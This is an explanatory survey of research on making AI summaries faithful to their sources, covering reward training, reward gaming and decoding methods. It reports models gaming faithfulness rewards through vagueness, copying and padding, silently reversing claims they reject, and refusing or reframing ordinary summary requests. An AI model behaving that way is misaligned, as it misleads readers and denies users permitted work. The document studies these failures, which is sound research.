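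The researchers tried a weak KL penalty (equivalent to a $\beta$ of about 0.11) and a stronger one (0.25), and used a higher sampling temperature with the weak one. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a model only on the 60% of references that the same classifier accepted. Three people then judged each model's summaries of 100 articles.

| Training | Classifier: entailed | People: supported | People: salient | Words per summary | Words found in the article |
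|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 21.7 | 68.9% |
| Filtered references | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 20.7 | 69.2% |
| Reward, stronger penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 20.1 | 72.1% |
| Reward, weak penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 17.7 | 75.0% |

*The columns headed "People" give the share of "yes" answers. All models have 11 billion parameters.*

The classifier worked much better as a reward than as a filter. With the weak penalty, raters judged summaries to be supported about twice as often as after ordinary training, and they also found the summaries more salient and more concise. The raters were told to answer "no" for any slight deviation, and they accepted only 23.6% of the journalists' own reference summaries.

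The summaries became about a fifth shorter and used more words from the article. Part of the gain may therefore come from copying, though the copied stretches stayed very short.

Easier material left less room for improvement. On Reddit posts, the reward raised the share of summaries that passed the classifier from 94.1% to 99.4%. When the Reddit-trained model summarized CNN/DailyMail articles, 95.0% passed, compared with 92.5% without the reward. Roit and colleagues also scored Reddit summaries from an earlier model whose reward came from general human preferences, and 94.6% passed, hardly more than with ordinary training. People who pick the better of two summaries may care more about qualities other than faithfulness, and preference training can even make a model less faithful.

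### Learning from pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is designed to reach the same best model $p^*$ without a separate reward model. It trains on pairs of summaries of the same source, one preferred ($S_w$) and one rejected ($S_l$).

Solving the formula for $p^*$ for the reward gives

$$r(X,S) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(S\mid X)}{p_0(S\mid X)} + \beta\log Z(X).$$

The last term is the same for both summaries, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. DPO assumes that the probability of preferring $S_w$ is $\sigma(r(X,S_w) - r(X,S_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Training then makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible by minimizing

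$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(S_w\mid X)}{p_0(S_w\mid X)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(S_l\mid X)}{p_0(S_l\mid X)}\right),$$

averaged over all pairs.

For the sleeping-pill trial, $S_w$ could be the faithful summary and $S_l$ the same summary with 32 minutes changed to 48. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If training doubles the probability of the faithful summary and halves that of the corrupted one, the loss with $\beta = 0.5$ falls to 0.41. The loss would also fall to 0.41 if the faithful summary became half as probable and the corrupted one an eighth as probable, because it depends only on how the two change relative to each other. DPO can therefore teach a model to avoid a planted error without making the faithful summary more likely.

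The pairs also have to resemble the mistakes and texts that matter. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of pairs while testing their own method, CANOE. Context-DPO trains on pairs of short answers to questions, one faithful to a passage and one not. SCOPE generates its own preference data for a particular task, in this test summarizing XSum articles.

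| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model's | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| Fine-tuning on CANOE's questions and answers | 62.2% | 55.2% |
| Context-DPO | 65.2% | 60.2% |
| SCOPE, trained on XSum | 70.3% | 68.3% |
| CANOE | 74.4% | 72.4% |

*Share of XSum summaries in which the judge model MiniCheck found support for every statement.*

Training on preference pairs of short answers did little to improve summaries and made Qwen's slightly worse. Pairs from the summarization task helped both models. CANOE did best, although its training data contain no summaries.

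### CANOE: rewards from short questions

A program can check a short answer more easily than a summary, so Si and colleagues built 10,000 questions from Wikidata, a database of facts such as "Super Mario, country of origin, Japan". GPT-4o wrote a passage and a question for each fact. Some questions are answered outright in the passage, while others require the model to link several facts or ignore unrelated passages. In a fourth group, the passage contradicts the real world, so a model that answers from memory gets the question wrong.

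The model reasons first, then writes a long answer in full sentences and a short one of a few words. It can earn three points:

- One if the short answer matches the known answer exactly.
- One if the long answer is good enough to replace the passage. The software gives the model the long answer instead of the passage, asks the question again and checks the new short answer.
- One if the output follows the required format.

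Training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several outputs for the same question, and each one's reward counts relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If four outputs score 3, 3, 1 and 1, their values of $A_i$ are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Training makes the first two more probable and the last two less probable, and a KL penalty again limits the drift.

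Across eleven test sets, Llama 3 8B's average score rose from 47.7 to 70.3, above GPT-4o's 58.8. Much of this gain comes from learning to answer briefly. On one set of questions, its exact matches rose from 11% to 83%, but the share of responses that contained the right answer rose only from 59% to 85%. When any response containing the right answer counts as correct, the average gain across the eleven sets is 16 points instead of 23.

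GPT-4o did better than CANOE at summarizing. On XSum, 80.7% of GPT-4o's summaries passed MiniCheck, compared with 75.7% for the best CANOE model, which is based on Qwen2.5 14B.

The reward for long answers also fails to penalize unsupported additions. If the question is how much longer the women slept, "They slept 32 minutes longer because the pill acts on the orexin system" would earn the full reward because a reader can find the 32 in it, even though the model added the mechanism.

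### FaithRL: rewards for each step

A reasoning model can reach the right answer through a false statement about the source, and a reward for the answer alone then reinforces the false statement too. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, designed FaithRL to prevent this in small reasoning models. (Another method from 2026 has the same name.)

FaithRL makes its own pairs of good and bad continuations from the model's mistakes. Suppose a model has to work out from the trial report how much longer the women on the pill slept:

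1. The model writes its reasoning: "The trial had 48 women. Half of them took the pill. They slept 48 minutes longer."
2. HHEM, the detector behind Vectara's leaderboard, compares each sentence with the report and flags the third.
3. The software cuts the reasoning before the flagged sentence and has the model continue again from "Half of them took the pill."
4. Training compares the two versions.

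If the original earns a reward $R$ and the new version earns $R'$, their shared opening effectively receives the average, $(R+R')/2$. The old ending receives $(R'-R)/2$ less than that average, and the new ending receives $(R'-R)/2$ more. With rewards of −1 and 1, the opening gets 0, the false sentence gets −1 and its replacement gets 1, so the model learns which sentence was wrong.

The model made the errors in these pairs itself, so the doubt about planted errors does not apply. But the replacements often contain errors too. For the weakest model, 61% of the replacements still contained a hallucination, compared with 88% of the originals.

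FaithRL also rewards sentences directly. If the final answer is wrong, every part of the output gets −1. If it is right, each supported sentence in the reasoning gets 1 and each unsupported one gets −1, before deductions for repetition.

Nie and colleagues trained models on 8,000 questions that require facts from several passages. They tested the models on five sets of questions, four of which they had not used in training. Another model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether the passages supported the answers.

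| Model | Faithful answers: before | Answer-only reward | FaithRL | Accuracy: before | Answer-only reward | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 77.3% | 79.8% | 44.9 | 38.7 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3% | 80.0% | 83.5% | 60.2 | 63.7 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% | 81.8% | 91.5% | 69.3 | 69.9 | 73.7 |

*Accuracy is an F1 score for word overlap with the correct answer.*

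Rewarding only correct answers made Qwen3-1.7B clearly less faithful. FaithRL avoided this decline, but it greatly improved faithfulness only in the model that was least faithful at the start. FaithRL also improved the DeepSeek model's results on mathematics, from 75.6% to 85.8% on one set of school problems.

The reasoning improved more than the answers. In the reasoning behind the DeepSeek model's correct answers to questions about news articles, the share of hallucinated sentences fell from 21% to 7.5%. For a summary, this matters only if fewer false reasoning steps lead to fewer false claims in the final text, which is all that most readers see.

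### PFaithBench: when to answer and when to decline

A model should not invent an answer when the source lacks one, but if it avoids this by always declining, it is faithful but useless. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests for both faults with PFaithBench. Each question comes with two nearly identical passages, only one of which contains the answer. For example, one question asks when Massachusetts first required children to go to school. The first passage mentions "compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852", and the second only "compulsory education". A model gets credit for the pair only if it answers correctly from the first passage and declines with the second.

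Most of the 39 models they tested answered without support more often than they declined without reason. Zhang and colleagues then trained four small models with GRPO and this reward:

| Passage | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Lacks the answer | −1 | −1 | 1 |

They also tested what happens when the answerable and unanswerable questions in training come from different collections. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

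| Test questions | Before training | Trained on pairs | Answerable from A, unanswerable from B | Answerable from B, unanswerable from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection A: several facts needed | 30.0% | 61.0% | 27.4% | 0.0% |
| Collection B: one fact needed | 39.5% | 75.3% | 31.5% | 14.7% |
| New collection, true passages | 45.1% | 76.0% | 61.4% | 14.3% |
| New collection, false passages | 19.1% | 42.4% | 24.8% | 7.6% |

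*Share of pairs in which the model answered correctly from one passage and declined with the other.*

Training on pairs helped on all four sets, including two from a collection not used in training. With mismatched data, the model apparently learned to recognize the collection instead of checking the passage. In the last column, it declined to answer 96% of the answerable questions from A and answered 83% of the unanswerable ones from B.

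The balance between answerable and unanswerable training questions matters just as much. Both Llama models answered almost every question when all the training questions were answerable, and never got a pair right when none were.

When the passage contains the answer, the reward scores a wrong answer above declining, which is odd if the goal is faithfulness. On the false passages, Llama 3.1 8B trained on pairs gave the passage's answer 47% of the time and declined 19% of the time. In the remaining third, it gave some other answer, presumably often the one it remembered, and the reward would score that above "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues also tried giving both wrong answers and declining a score of −1 on such questions, and the balance between questions had a similar effect.

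### Do the gains reach summaries?

CANOE, FaithRL and PFaithBench train models on short questions, and most of their tests are short questions too. Only CANOE's tests included summaries, and its gain of about 10 points on XSum shows that some of the benefit carries over to summarization. Nie and colleagues state that their results don't establish whether FaithRL works for long-form writing.

Only part of the gain will probably appear in summaries, because even a short summary makes many claims, while a short question has one right answer. A model asked for a database fact, such as Super Mario's country of origin, has no chance to drop a hedge, overgeneralize from a sample or confuse one speaker with another. Training on such facts can teach a model to prefer the source to its memory, but it gives the model no practice in avoiding the errors common in summaries of research or meetings.

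PFaithBench's training may be most useful when someone asks for a summary of a subject that the documents don't cover, because that request closely resembles an unanswerable question. The benchmark doesn't include such requests, though. In an ordinary summary, the equivalent of "I don't know" is leaving a detail out, so a reward would have to distinguish sensible omissions from harmful ones.

All the trained models were also fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters. FaithRL's results suggest that already faithful models have less to gain.

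### How models game the rewards

A model learns whatever raises its score, and there are easier ways to do that than understanding the source.

When trained with Roit and colleagues' entailment reward, the smallest T5 model (220 million parameters) shortened its summaries to about half the length of the references. The larger models barely shortened theirs under the same settings. The researchers suggest that a larger starting model assigns a lower probability to stripped-down summaries, which makes the KL penalty more effective. They tracked summary length throughout training, which is a simple way to detect this shortening.

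A model can make its summaries more faithful by making them vaguer. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose entailment verdict changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27, the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something broader, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts. This change corrects the summary if the article doesn't mention Florida, but a model could keep removing detail until nothing specific remains. An entailment check can't detect this, so the researchers also had people rate salience. The ratings rose, which suggests that the vagueness had not gone too far.

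When Si and colleagues trained Llama with ordinary GRPO on their short questions, it began to answer requests for longer text with fragments copied from the source. GPT-4o's average quality rating for Llama's long outputs fell from 64.3 to 23.5. The faithfulness score became meaningless, because a copied fragment is nearly always supported. Adding the reward for long answers raised the quality rating to 79.7. That reward discourages bare fragments because the long answer has to make sense without the passage.

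**Padding with true statements.** FaithRL's reward for each supported sentence encouraged the DeepSeek model to repeat itself. When asked whether the director of *Wild City* or of *Codine* was born earlier, it kept restating who had directed which film. It mentioned both birth dates but never compared them. Nie and colleagues therefore deduct from the reward when a supported sentence closely resembles an earlier one, and the deduction grows each time the reasoning returns to the same point. Removing this deduction lowered the model's average accuracy by about one point, while removing a separate penalty for repeated phrases lowered it by almost eight.

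**Exploiting the classifier's errors.** One article mentioned a man called Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary by Roit and colleagues' best model called him the Irish ambassador. He had been an ambassador, and the classifier may also have learned this in training. The classifier accepted most of the unsupported summaries that the researchers inspected, many of which added names, numbers or job titles.

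In the XSum table, the classifier accepted at least half of the summaries that people rejected from the model with ordinary training. For the model trained with the weak penalty, it accepted nearly nine in ten of the rejected summaries. The gap between the classifier's pass rate and the human one hardly changed, so the model doesn't seem to have learned to make new kinds of errors that the classifier misses. It mostly stopped making the errors that the classifier could detect and kept making the others, which more training against the same classifier would do little to reduce.

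The usual check is to evaluate with a different judge from the one used in training. Si and colleagues used MiniCheck, which was not part of their reward, and Nie and colleagues used Qwen3-32B after training with HHEM. They also compared HHEM with human labels on 200 responses and found a precision of 86% and a recall of 83%, so a model trained with it can learn from a fair number of mistakes. A second judge helps only if it misses different errors, and any large model might know Kevin O'Malley's job and so miss the error when a summary adds it. Human readers who check each claim against the article are slower, but they were the ones who found that error.

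## Do models alter claims that they take to be false or harmful?

Training can also teach a model to resist certain claims. If such a model summarizes a leaflet that tells parents to put babies to sleep on their stomachs, it might soften the advice, refuse the task or report the opposite. *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, a paper from October 2026, calls this alignment-induced unfaithfulness, where alignment means training in desired behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests. Most tests of faithfulness use harmless, accurate sources, so they would miss the problem.

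### Pairs of documents with one difference

The researchers built FaithConflict, a dataset of 940 pairs of short reports that average 264 words. Each report presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by many institutions. The reports in a pair are identical except for the claim. One makes a claim that a model would accept, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the other makes one it would reject, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth.

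| Topics | Pairs | A claim that models would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (health, science, stereotypes) | 386 | Infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. |
| Knowledge (facts, mathematics) | 248 | The integral of $x^3$ is $x^4 + C$. |
| Contested (politics, history, open questions) | 306 | Immigration lowers the wages of native-born workers. |

The contested topics are a control, because the researchers expected models to have no firm belief about them.

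The researchers asked 22 models for a one-sentence summary of every document. Several were the same model at different stages of training. A judge model decided whether each summary was faithful. Llama 3.1 70B faithfully reported 95.7% of the claims it accepted but only 69.6% of those it rejected, a gap of 26.1 percentage points. A gap of zero would mean that a model reports claims equally faithfully whether or not it accepts them.

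The pairs about mathematics and everyday facts best isolate the effect of a claim's truth. In the pairs about stereotypes, which make up 282 of the 386 safety pairs, the rejected claim is usually insulting as well as false. One pair contrasts "Race does not determine behavior, intelligence, or character" with a claim that Black people are harder to work with. A model could misreport the second claim because it is false, because it is offensive, or for both reasons.

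### From softening to silent reversal

The judge sorted the outputs into eight types. These invented examples, based on the judge's instructions, show what each type would look like for a report claiming that a study confirmed the Sun orbits the Earth.

| Type | Summary | Counts as faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful report | A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. | Yes |
| Transparent disclaimer | A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. [Note: This contradicts established astronomy.] | Yes |
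| Hedging | A study claims that the Sun orbits the Earth. | No |
| Editorial label | A study falsely concluded that the Sun orbits the Earth. | No |
| Appended correction | A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. However, the Earth orbits the Sun. | No |
| Reframing | A satirical text imagines a study in which the Sun orbits the Earth. | No |
| Refusal | I can't summarize this document. | No |
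| Silent reversal | A study confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun. | No |

Reversing a claim without saying so does the most damage, because readers come away thinking the document states the opposite of what it does and have no reason to suspect the change. This is an intrinsic hallucination. When GPT-4o summarized a report claiming that same-sex parents raise psychologically damaged children, it wrote that the study had found no evidence of harm.

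Some of the other failures are debatable. An appended correction differs from a transparent disclaimer mainly in layout. The judge also had to count "according to the document" as hedging, although attributing a dubious claim to its source is often the most accurate way to report it. The gap therefore includes both dangerous errors and cautious wording that many readers would welcome.

The judge applied these rules consistently. Five people labelled 100 of the outputs, and the judge agreed with their majority verdict every time on whether the summary was faithful.

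### Larger models had larger gaps

Every model was less faithful when reporting rejected claims than when reporting accepted ones. The gap ranged from 3.8 points for a version of Tulu 3 8B trained without safety examples to 32.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was 20.5 points for GPT-4o and 15.8 points for DeepSeek-V3. In all five families with two sizes of finished model, the larger model had the larger gap.

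| Family | Smaller model | Gap | Larger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 7.2 | 70B | 26.1 |
| Tulu 3 | 8B | 23.2 | 70B | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 | 7B | 11.6 | 32B | 21.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | 10.7 | 27B | 13.5 |
| Aya Expanse | 8B | 14.3 | 32B | 21.1 |

The researchers suggest that larger models have firmer beliefs, detect conflicts more reliably and have learned a stronger tendency to suppress such claims. However, size does not reliably predict the gap across model families. DeepSeek-V3 is much larger than Llama 3.1 70B but had a smaller gap.

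The average gap was 30.7 points on safety topics, 16.8 on knowledge and about zero on contested topics. The researchers take this as evidence that a model alters a claim only when it is confident that the claim is wrong. This would fit Belem and colleagues' finding that belief didn't predict changes in certainty, since the sources in that study were ordinary research findings rather than obvious falsehoods. But the contested group includes a claim that the Armenian genocide is disputed and exaggerated for political purposes, which most models would presumably reject. If models reported such claims as faithfully as the rest of the group, then disagreeing with a claim isn't enough to make a model alter it.

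### Much of Claude's gap consists of refusals

The gap treats every failure alike, which makes models with very different habits look similar. On the safety documents with rejected claims, four models produced these results:

| Model | Faithful | Silent reversal | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.7% | 27.5% | 0% |
| Tulu 3 70B, after DPO | 36.3% | 46.9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.4% | 14.5% | 1.3% |
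| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.0% | 1.3% | 46.6% |

*The remaining outputs hedged, labelled, corrected or reframed the claim.*

Refusals make up about four-fifths of Claude's failures on these topics. A refusal doesn't help someone with a legitimate reason to want the summary, but it doesn't misreport the document, and the reader knows that the summary is missing. If we leave out all the documents that Claude refused to summarize, its gap over the whole dataset falls from 32 points to about 16, which is smaller than GPT-4o's.

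Tulu's result is much more worrying. Almost half of its summaries on these topics told the reader the opposite of what the document stated.

Asking models to reason before summarizing widened the gap for Llama 3.1 70B from 26.1 to 40.7 points but narrowed it for the finished Tulu 3 70B from 31.4 to 26.5. With this prompt, Claude faithfully reported only 10.3% of the claims it rejected and only 42.4% of those it accepted. It treated 31% of the documents with accepted claims as fictional, satirical or hypothetical.

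Disagreement can't explain that last figure. More likely, Claude became suspicious of the documents because they describe a huge study but give almost no data from it. The documents are fabricated, so its suspicion was correct, but acting on it was still a poor way to carry out a request for a summary.

### Does safety training cause it?

The researchers followed four models through their training. After supervised fine-tuning came DPO, and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

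| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

*Gaps in percentage points.*

The gap at least doubled during DPO in all four models. In Tulu 3 70B, DPO raised the rate of silent reversals on safety topics, in which the model replaces a claim without saying so, from 6.2% to 46.9%. It raised hedging only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

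*Emergent Unfaithfulness* suggests that this may happen because DPO's pairs mark a faithful summary of a harmful document as the worse output. The researchers checked this indirectly by running matched faithful and unfaithful responses to the documents through the reward model released with Tulu 3, which scores how good an output is. It scored the faithful response higher in 97% of pairs on contested topics and 79% on safety topics, so it didn't generally reward misreporting. But it favored faithful responses less where the models did worse, scoring them higher in only half of the pairs on health misinformation and 23% of those on plain factual errors.

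A more direct test was to remove the safety examples. The researchers trained their own models from Llama 3.1 8B on Tulu's data, with and without the examples that a classifier had marked as safety-related. After DPO, the gaps were:

| Training data | Safety topics | Knowledge | Contested | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 | 21.8 |
| Without safety examples | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

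Removing the safety examples clearly took effect, since the model's average score on safety tests fell from 80.1 to 48.4. But four-fifths of the gap on safety topics remained, and the overall gap fell by only 1.6 points, which could easily be chance. Safety examples seem to cause part of the problem on sensitive topics and little of it elsewhere.

The rest could come from training that rewards correct answers. A model that has learned to correct a user's mistakes may also correct a document's. This explanation would fit the reward model's preference for correcting factual errors, though the experiment doesn't test it.

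Some silent reversals may be ordinary errors, in which the model writes what it learned in training instead of what the document says. Older summarizers made this kind of error when they replaced names in an article with names they had learned. The researchers argue that the models are capable of the task because they report accepted claims almost perfectly. But accepted claims match what the models learned in training, so a model that made little use of the document could still report them correctly.

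Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, also found that models silently correct false claims on topics that aren't sensitive. In one example, a student's text describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period, and the summary changes these details to China and the Spring and Autumn period. The researchers replaced names and other entities in 1,000 Wikipedia texts. They then had GPT-4o and several other OpenAI and Llama models summarize the texts, rephrase them and answer questions about them, and checked whether the models kept the replacements or restored the originals. Larger models restored the originals more often, which agrees with the results on FaithConflict.

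That test can't always separate memory from inference, because the rest of the article may still point to the original name. For example, if a biography mentions ancient Chinese states throughout, a model could infer that "US philosopher" is an error.

The evidence also does not show that DPO itself is the cause. Another training method might have produced the same habits from the same preference pairs, and the researchers say that separating the effects of the method and the data would require training models with several methods on identical data. Supervised fine-tuning also contributed more in their own run, where it accounted for 9.7 of the final 21.8 points, than in the released Tulu models.

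### Real health posts

FaithConflict's documents are unusually forceful because each presents its claim as the settled result of a major study. The researchers therefore also gave seven models 328 Reddit posts, averaging only 38 words each, from a collection of health misinformation.

With a plain request, the models' summaries failed the test for 37% to 46% of the posts. Silent reversals almost disappeared, occurring in 2 of 4,592 outputs across two prompts. The most common failure was now softening, which occurred in 23% to 34% of outputs. The researchers suggest that informal posts assert their claims less forcefully, so models soften them instead of reversing them.

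The failure rates probably overstate the harm. "The author claims that vaccines alter DNA" would count as hedging, even though it accurately summarizes a post that makes that claim. There were also no matching posts with true claims, which would have shown whether models also soften confident posts when the claim is true. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* describes the rates as a lower bound on alignment-induced unfaithfulness, but without that comparison they look more like an upper bound.

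Reasoning first lowered the average failure rate on these posts from 41% to 31%, another sign that its effect depends on the document.

The problem remained on the original documents when models instead had to decide whether a document supported or contradicted a claim stated in it, or did neither. On this task, the open models had an average gap of 33.0 points on safety topics. Judge models used in automatic evaluation perform much the same task, so a judge with this problem could mark a faithful summary of a false document as unsupported.

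### Can instructions or new training pairs fix it?

The researchers told 15 models to report only what the document stated and to add no "knowledge, opinion, or judgment" of their own. The share of rejected claims reported faithfully changed as follows for six of them:

| Model | Plain request | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.2% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6% | 86.8% |
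| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7% | 75.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 73.2% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.7% | 80.1% |

Li and colleagues found that a simple instruction cut silent corrections by about half. They report that it made five of the 15 models worse, but one of those five didn't change and another fell by only 0.3 points.

Gemma's faithfulness declined because the instruction banned comments such as disclaimers. On documents about stereotypes, Gemma had often reported the claim and added a separate disclaimer, which counts as faithful. With the instruction, the disclaimers disappeared, and its faithfulness on those documents fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. An instruction that allowed a clearly separated note might have avoided this, but the researchers didn't test one.

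Even GPT-4o still reversed some claims when given the instruction. One document stated that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose, but GPT-4o's summary reported evidence refuting that claim.

The researchers also tried to repair the training by rerunning DPO on the pre-DPO version of Tulu 3 8B, with 1,119 pairs in which the better output was a faithful summary of a document with a rejected claim. The resulting model had a gap of 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the released DPO model.

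The new pairs avoided most of the increase in the gap that ordinary DPO had caused, but they didn't leave the model more even-handed than it was at the start, when its gap in the same test was only 6.3 points. The researchers also didn't measure whether the retrained model still refused dangerous requests, so it isn't known whether the improvement made the model less safe.

A third experiment adjusted a pattern in Gemma 3 27B's internal activity while it wrote. The pattern differed between documents with accepted claims and documents with rejected ones. Adjusting it raised faithfulness from 76% to 93% on 100 test cases, but too strong an adjustment lost the benefit. The pattern seems to separate words for reporting, such as "according", from words for objecting, such as "despite" and "unfortunately". Because this is a difference in wording, the pattern probably doesn't control faithfulness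 in general.

### What does a summary owe the reader of a false document?

The case for reporting the claim unchanged is that the user asked what the document says. A moderator who checks health leaflets needs to know if a leaflet recommends putting babies to sleep on their stomachs. If a summary silently reversed this advice, the leaflet would look safe. A clinical note should likewise record what a patient reported even if it conflicts with medical knowledge, because the patient's account is part of the evidence.

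Models can also be wrong about what is false. One FaithConflict document reports a proof that P equals NP, which would settle a famous open problem in mathematics. No such proof exists, but if someone found one after a model's training ended, the model would hide the news by "correcting" the report.

The argument for altering such claims is that many people read only the summary. A parent who reads "A large study confirmed that infants should sleep on their stomachs" could act on it, and the summary may have left out everything in the document that would have made the parent suspicious. A faithful summary can therefore spread a dangerous claim further than the original did.

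A separate disclaimer largely meets both demands. The parent gets a warning, the moderator still learns what the leaflet recommends, and anyone who doubts the warning can check it. The disclaimer has to be clearly marked off from the summary, or readers may think the document itself expressed the doubt. It also takes space, so FaithConflict's request for a single sentence may have discouraged models from adding one. In software that passes summaries on automatically, the disclaimer could go in its own field.

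The right response also depends on what the user asks. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* limits its argument to people who ask what a source says. Someone who asks whether to follow the source's advice needs the model's own judgment.

Models can be too accepting of false or harmful claims. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues replaced the real treatments in reports of randomized trials with nonsense words, toxic substances and other implausible alternatives, then asked models which treatment worked better. The models overwhelmingly accepted the evidence and answered confidently, without a warning. A warning would have been appropriate because these questions called for a medical judgment, whereas the FaithConflict requests called only for a report. The two studies used different documents and tasks, but together they suggest that models don't reliably recognize whether a person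 wants a judgment or a report.

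## What can be corrected without retraining the model?

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, but they can reduce its errors in other ways. The easiest is to reword the request. Asking models to preserve the document's level of certainty or to report disputed claims as written usually helped somewhat, but asking for accuracy made most models' conclusions broader. The other options are to change how the software picks each word, split the task into steps, or correct the finished draft.

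### Comparing predictions with and without the source

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding (CAD), which tries to reduce the influence of what the model remembers from training. For every token, the model makes two predictions, one from the source and the prompt and one from the prompt alone. Each prediction gives every candidate token $y$ a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities. CAD picks the next token using

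$$\text{softmax}\left[(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y \mid \text{source, prompt}) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y \mid \text{prompt})\right].$$

Both predictions also depend on the tokens already written. CAD weights each token by $p_{\text{with}}^{1+\alpha} / p_{\text{without}}^{\alpha}$, so it favours words that the source made more probable. At $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary decoding, and Shi and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.5$ for summaries.

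These invented examples, each with two candidate words, show what happens at $\alpha = 0.5$:

| Source | Candidate | With the source | Without it | After CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. | Mars (correct) | 40% | 1% | 84% |
| | Paris | 60% | 99% | 16% |
| The Games took place in Paris, with the riding events in Versailles. | Paris (correct) | 90% | 99.9% | 46% |
| | Versailles | 10% | 0.1% | 54% |
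| The sleeping-pill report | 32 minutes (correct) | 40% | 50% | 35% |
| | 48 minutes | 60% | 50% | 65% |

CAD corrects the first example, where the model's memory contradicts the source. In the second, memory and source agree, and CAD penalizes the correct word because the model gives it a high probability even without the source. In the third, memory favours neither number, so CAD only strengthens the model's existing mistake. CAD should therefore help with errors caused by remembered associations, but not with errors where the model mixes up details within the source.

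Shi and colleagues found improvements for all eight models they tested on CNN/DailyMail and XSum. For LLaMA 30B, the score on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency, rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN/DailyMail and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum. But they compared CAD with random sampling, which sometimes picks improbable words. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) used a harder baseline, always picking the most probable token, and tested a newer model, Llama 3 70B.

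| Decoding | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | TofuEval, main topics | TofuEval, marginal topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.4 | 85.3 | 81.6 | 61.2 |
| CAD | 91.0 | 84.3 | 87.3 | 73.6 |
| AdaCAD | 95.0 | 85.8 | 88.1 | 75.8 |

*AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well the source supports a summary; higher is better.*

CAD's gains on news disappeared, but it helped a lot with summaries of interviews and meetings, especially on marginal topics. Those are the summaries to which most models added outside information, so CAD should help most there.

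The harm in the Versailles example also occurs in practice. CAD lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 64.0% on questions whose passages agreed with what the model had learned in training, although it raised accuracy from 51.6% to 79.6% on questions whose passages contradicted what the model had learned.

AdaCAD reduces this harm by choosing a new $\alpha$ for each token. It measures the difference between the two predictions on a scale from 0 to 1 and uses the result as $\alpha$, with a minimum of 0.3 for summaries. At 0.3, the correct words in the Mars and Versailles examples would each get a probability of about 70%. AdaCAD's accuracy on the two sets of questions was 86.4% and 62.8%, so it lost much of CAD's gain but avoided most of the harm.

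In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) tested newer models on TofuEval. CAD raised the AlignScore of two Llama 3.1 models by two to three points but lowered that of Ministral 3 8B from 68.9 to 64.6. Their method, which mostly switches between the two predictions instead of contrasting them, did best on all three models.

However, that method aims to protect answers that the model already knows, and this can conflict with faithfulness. A model asked when the US normalized relations with China correctly remembered January 1, 1979, and the method kept that date even though the passage mentioned only an announcement in 1978. The scores should also be read with some caution, because summaries that the models wrote without seeing the transcript still scored between 24 and 40.

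A simpler alternative raises the logit of every token that appears in the source. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that this beat CAD on XSum by about 20 FactKB points for Llama 3 8B, but the comparison left out ordinary decoding. The method also encourages copying, and it would favour 48 as much as 32 in the sleeping-pill example.

Contrasting predictions only where something looks wrong seems more promising. *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first samples an ordinary answer and keeps it if its words appear in the passage. Otherwise, it tries up to two replacements generated by contrasting the predictions, and rejects any that repeat the model's answer from memory.

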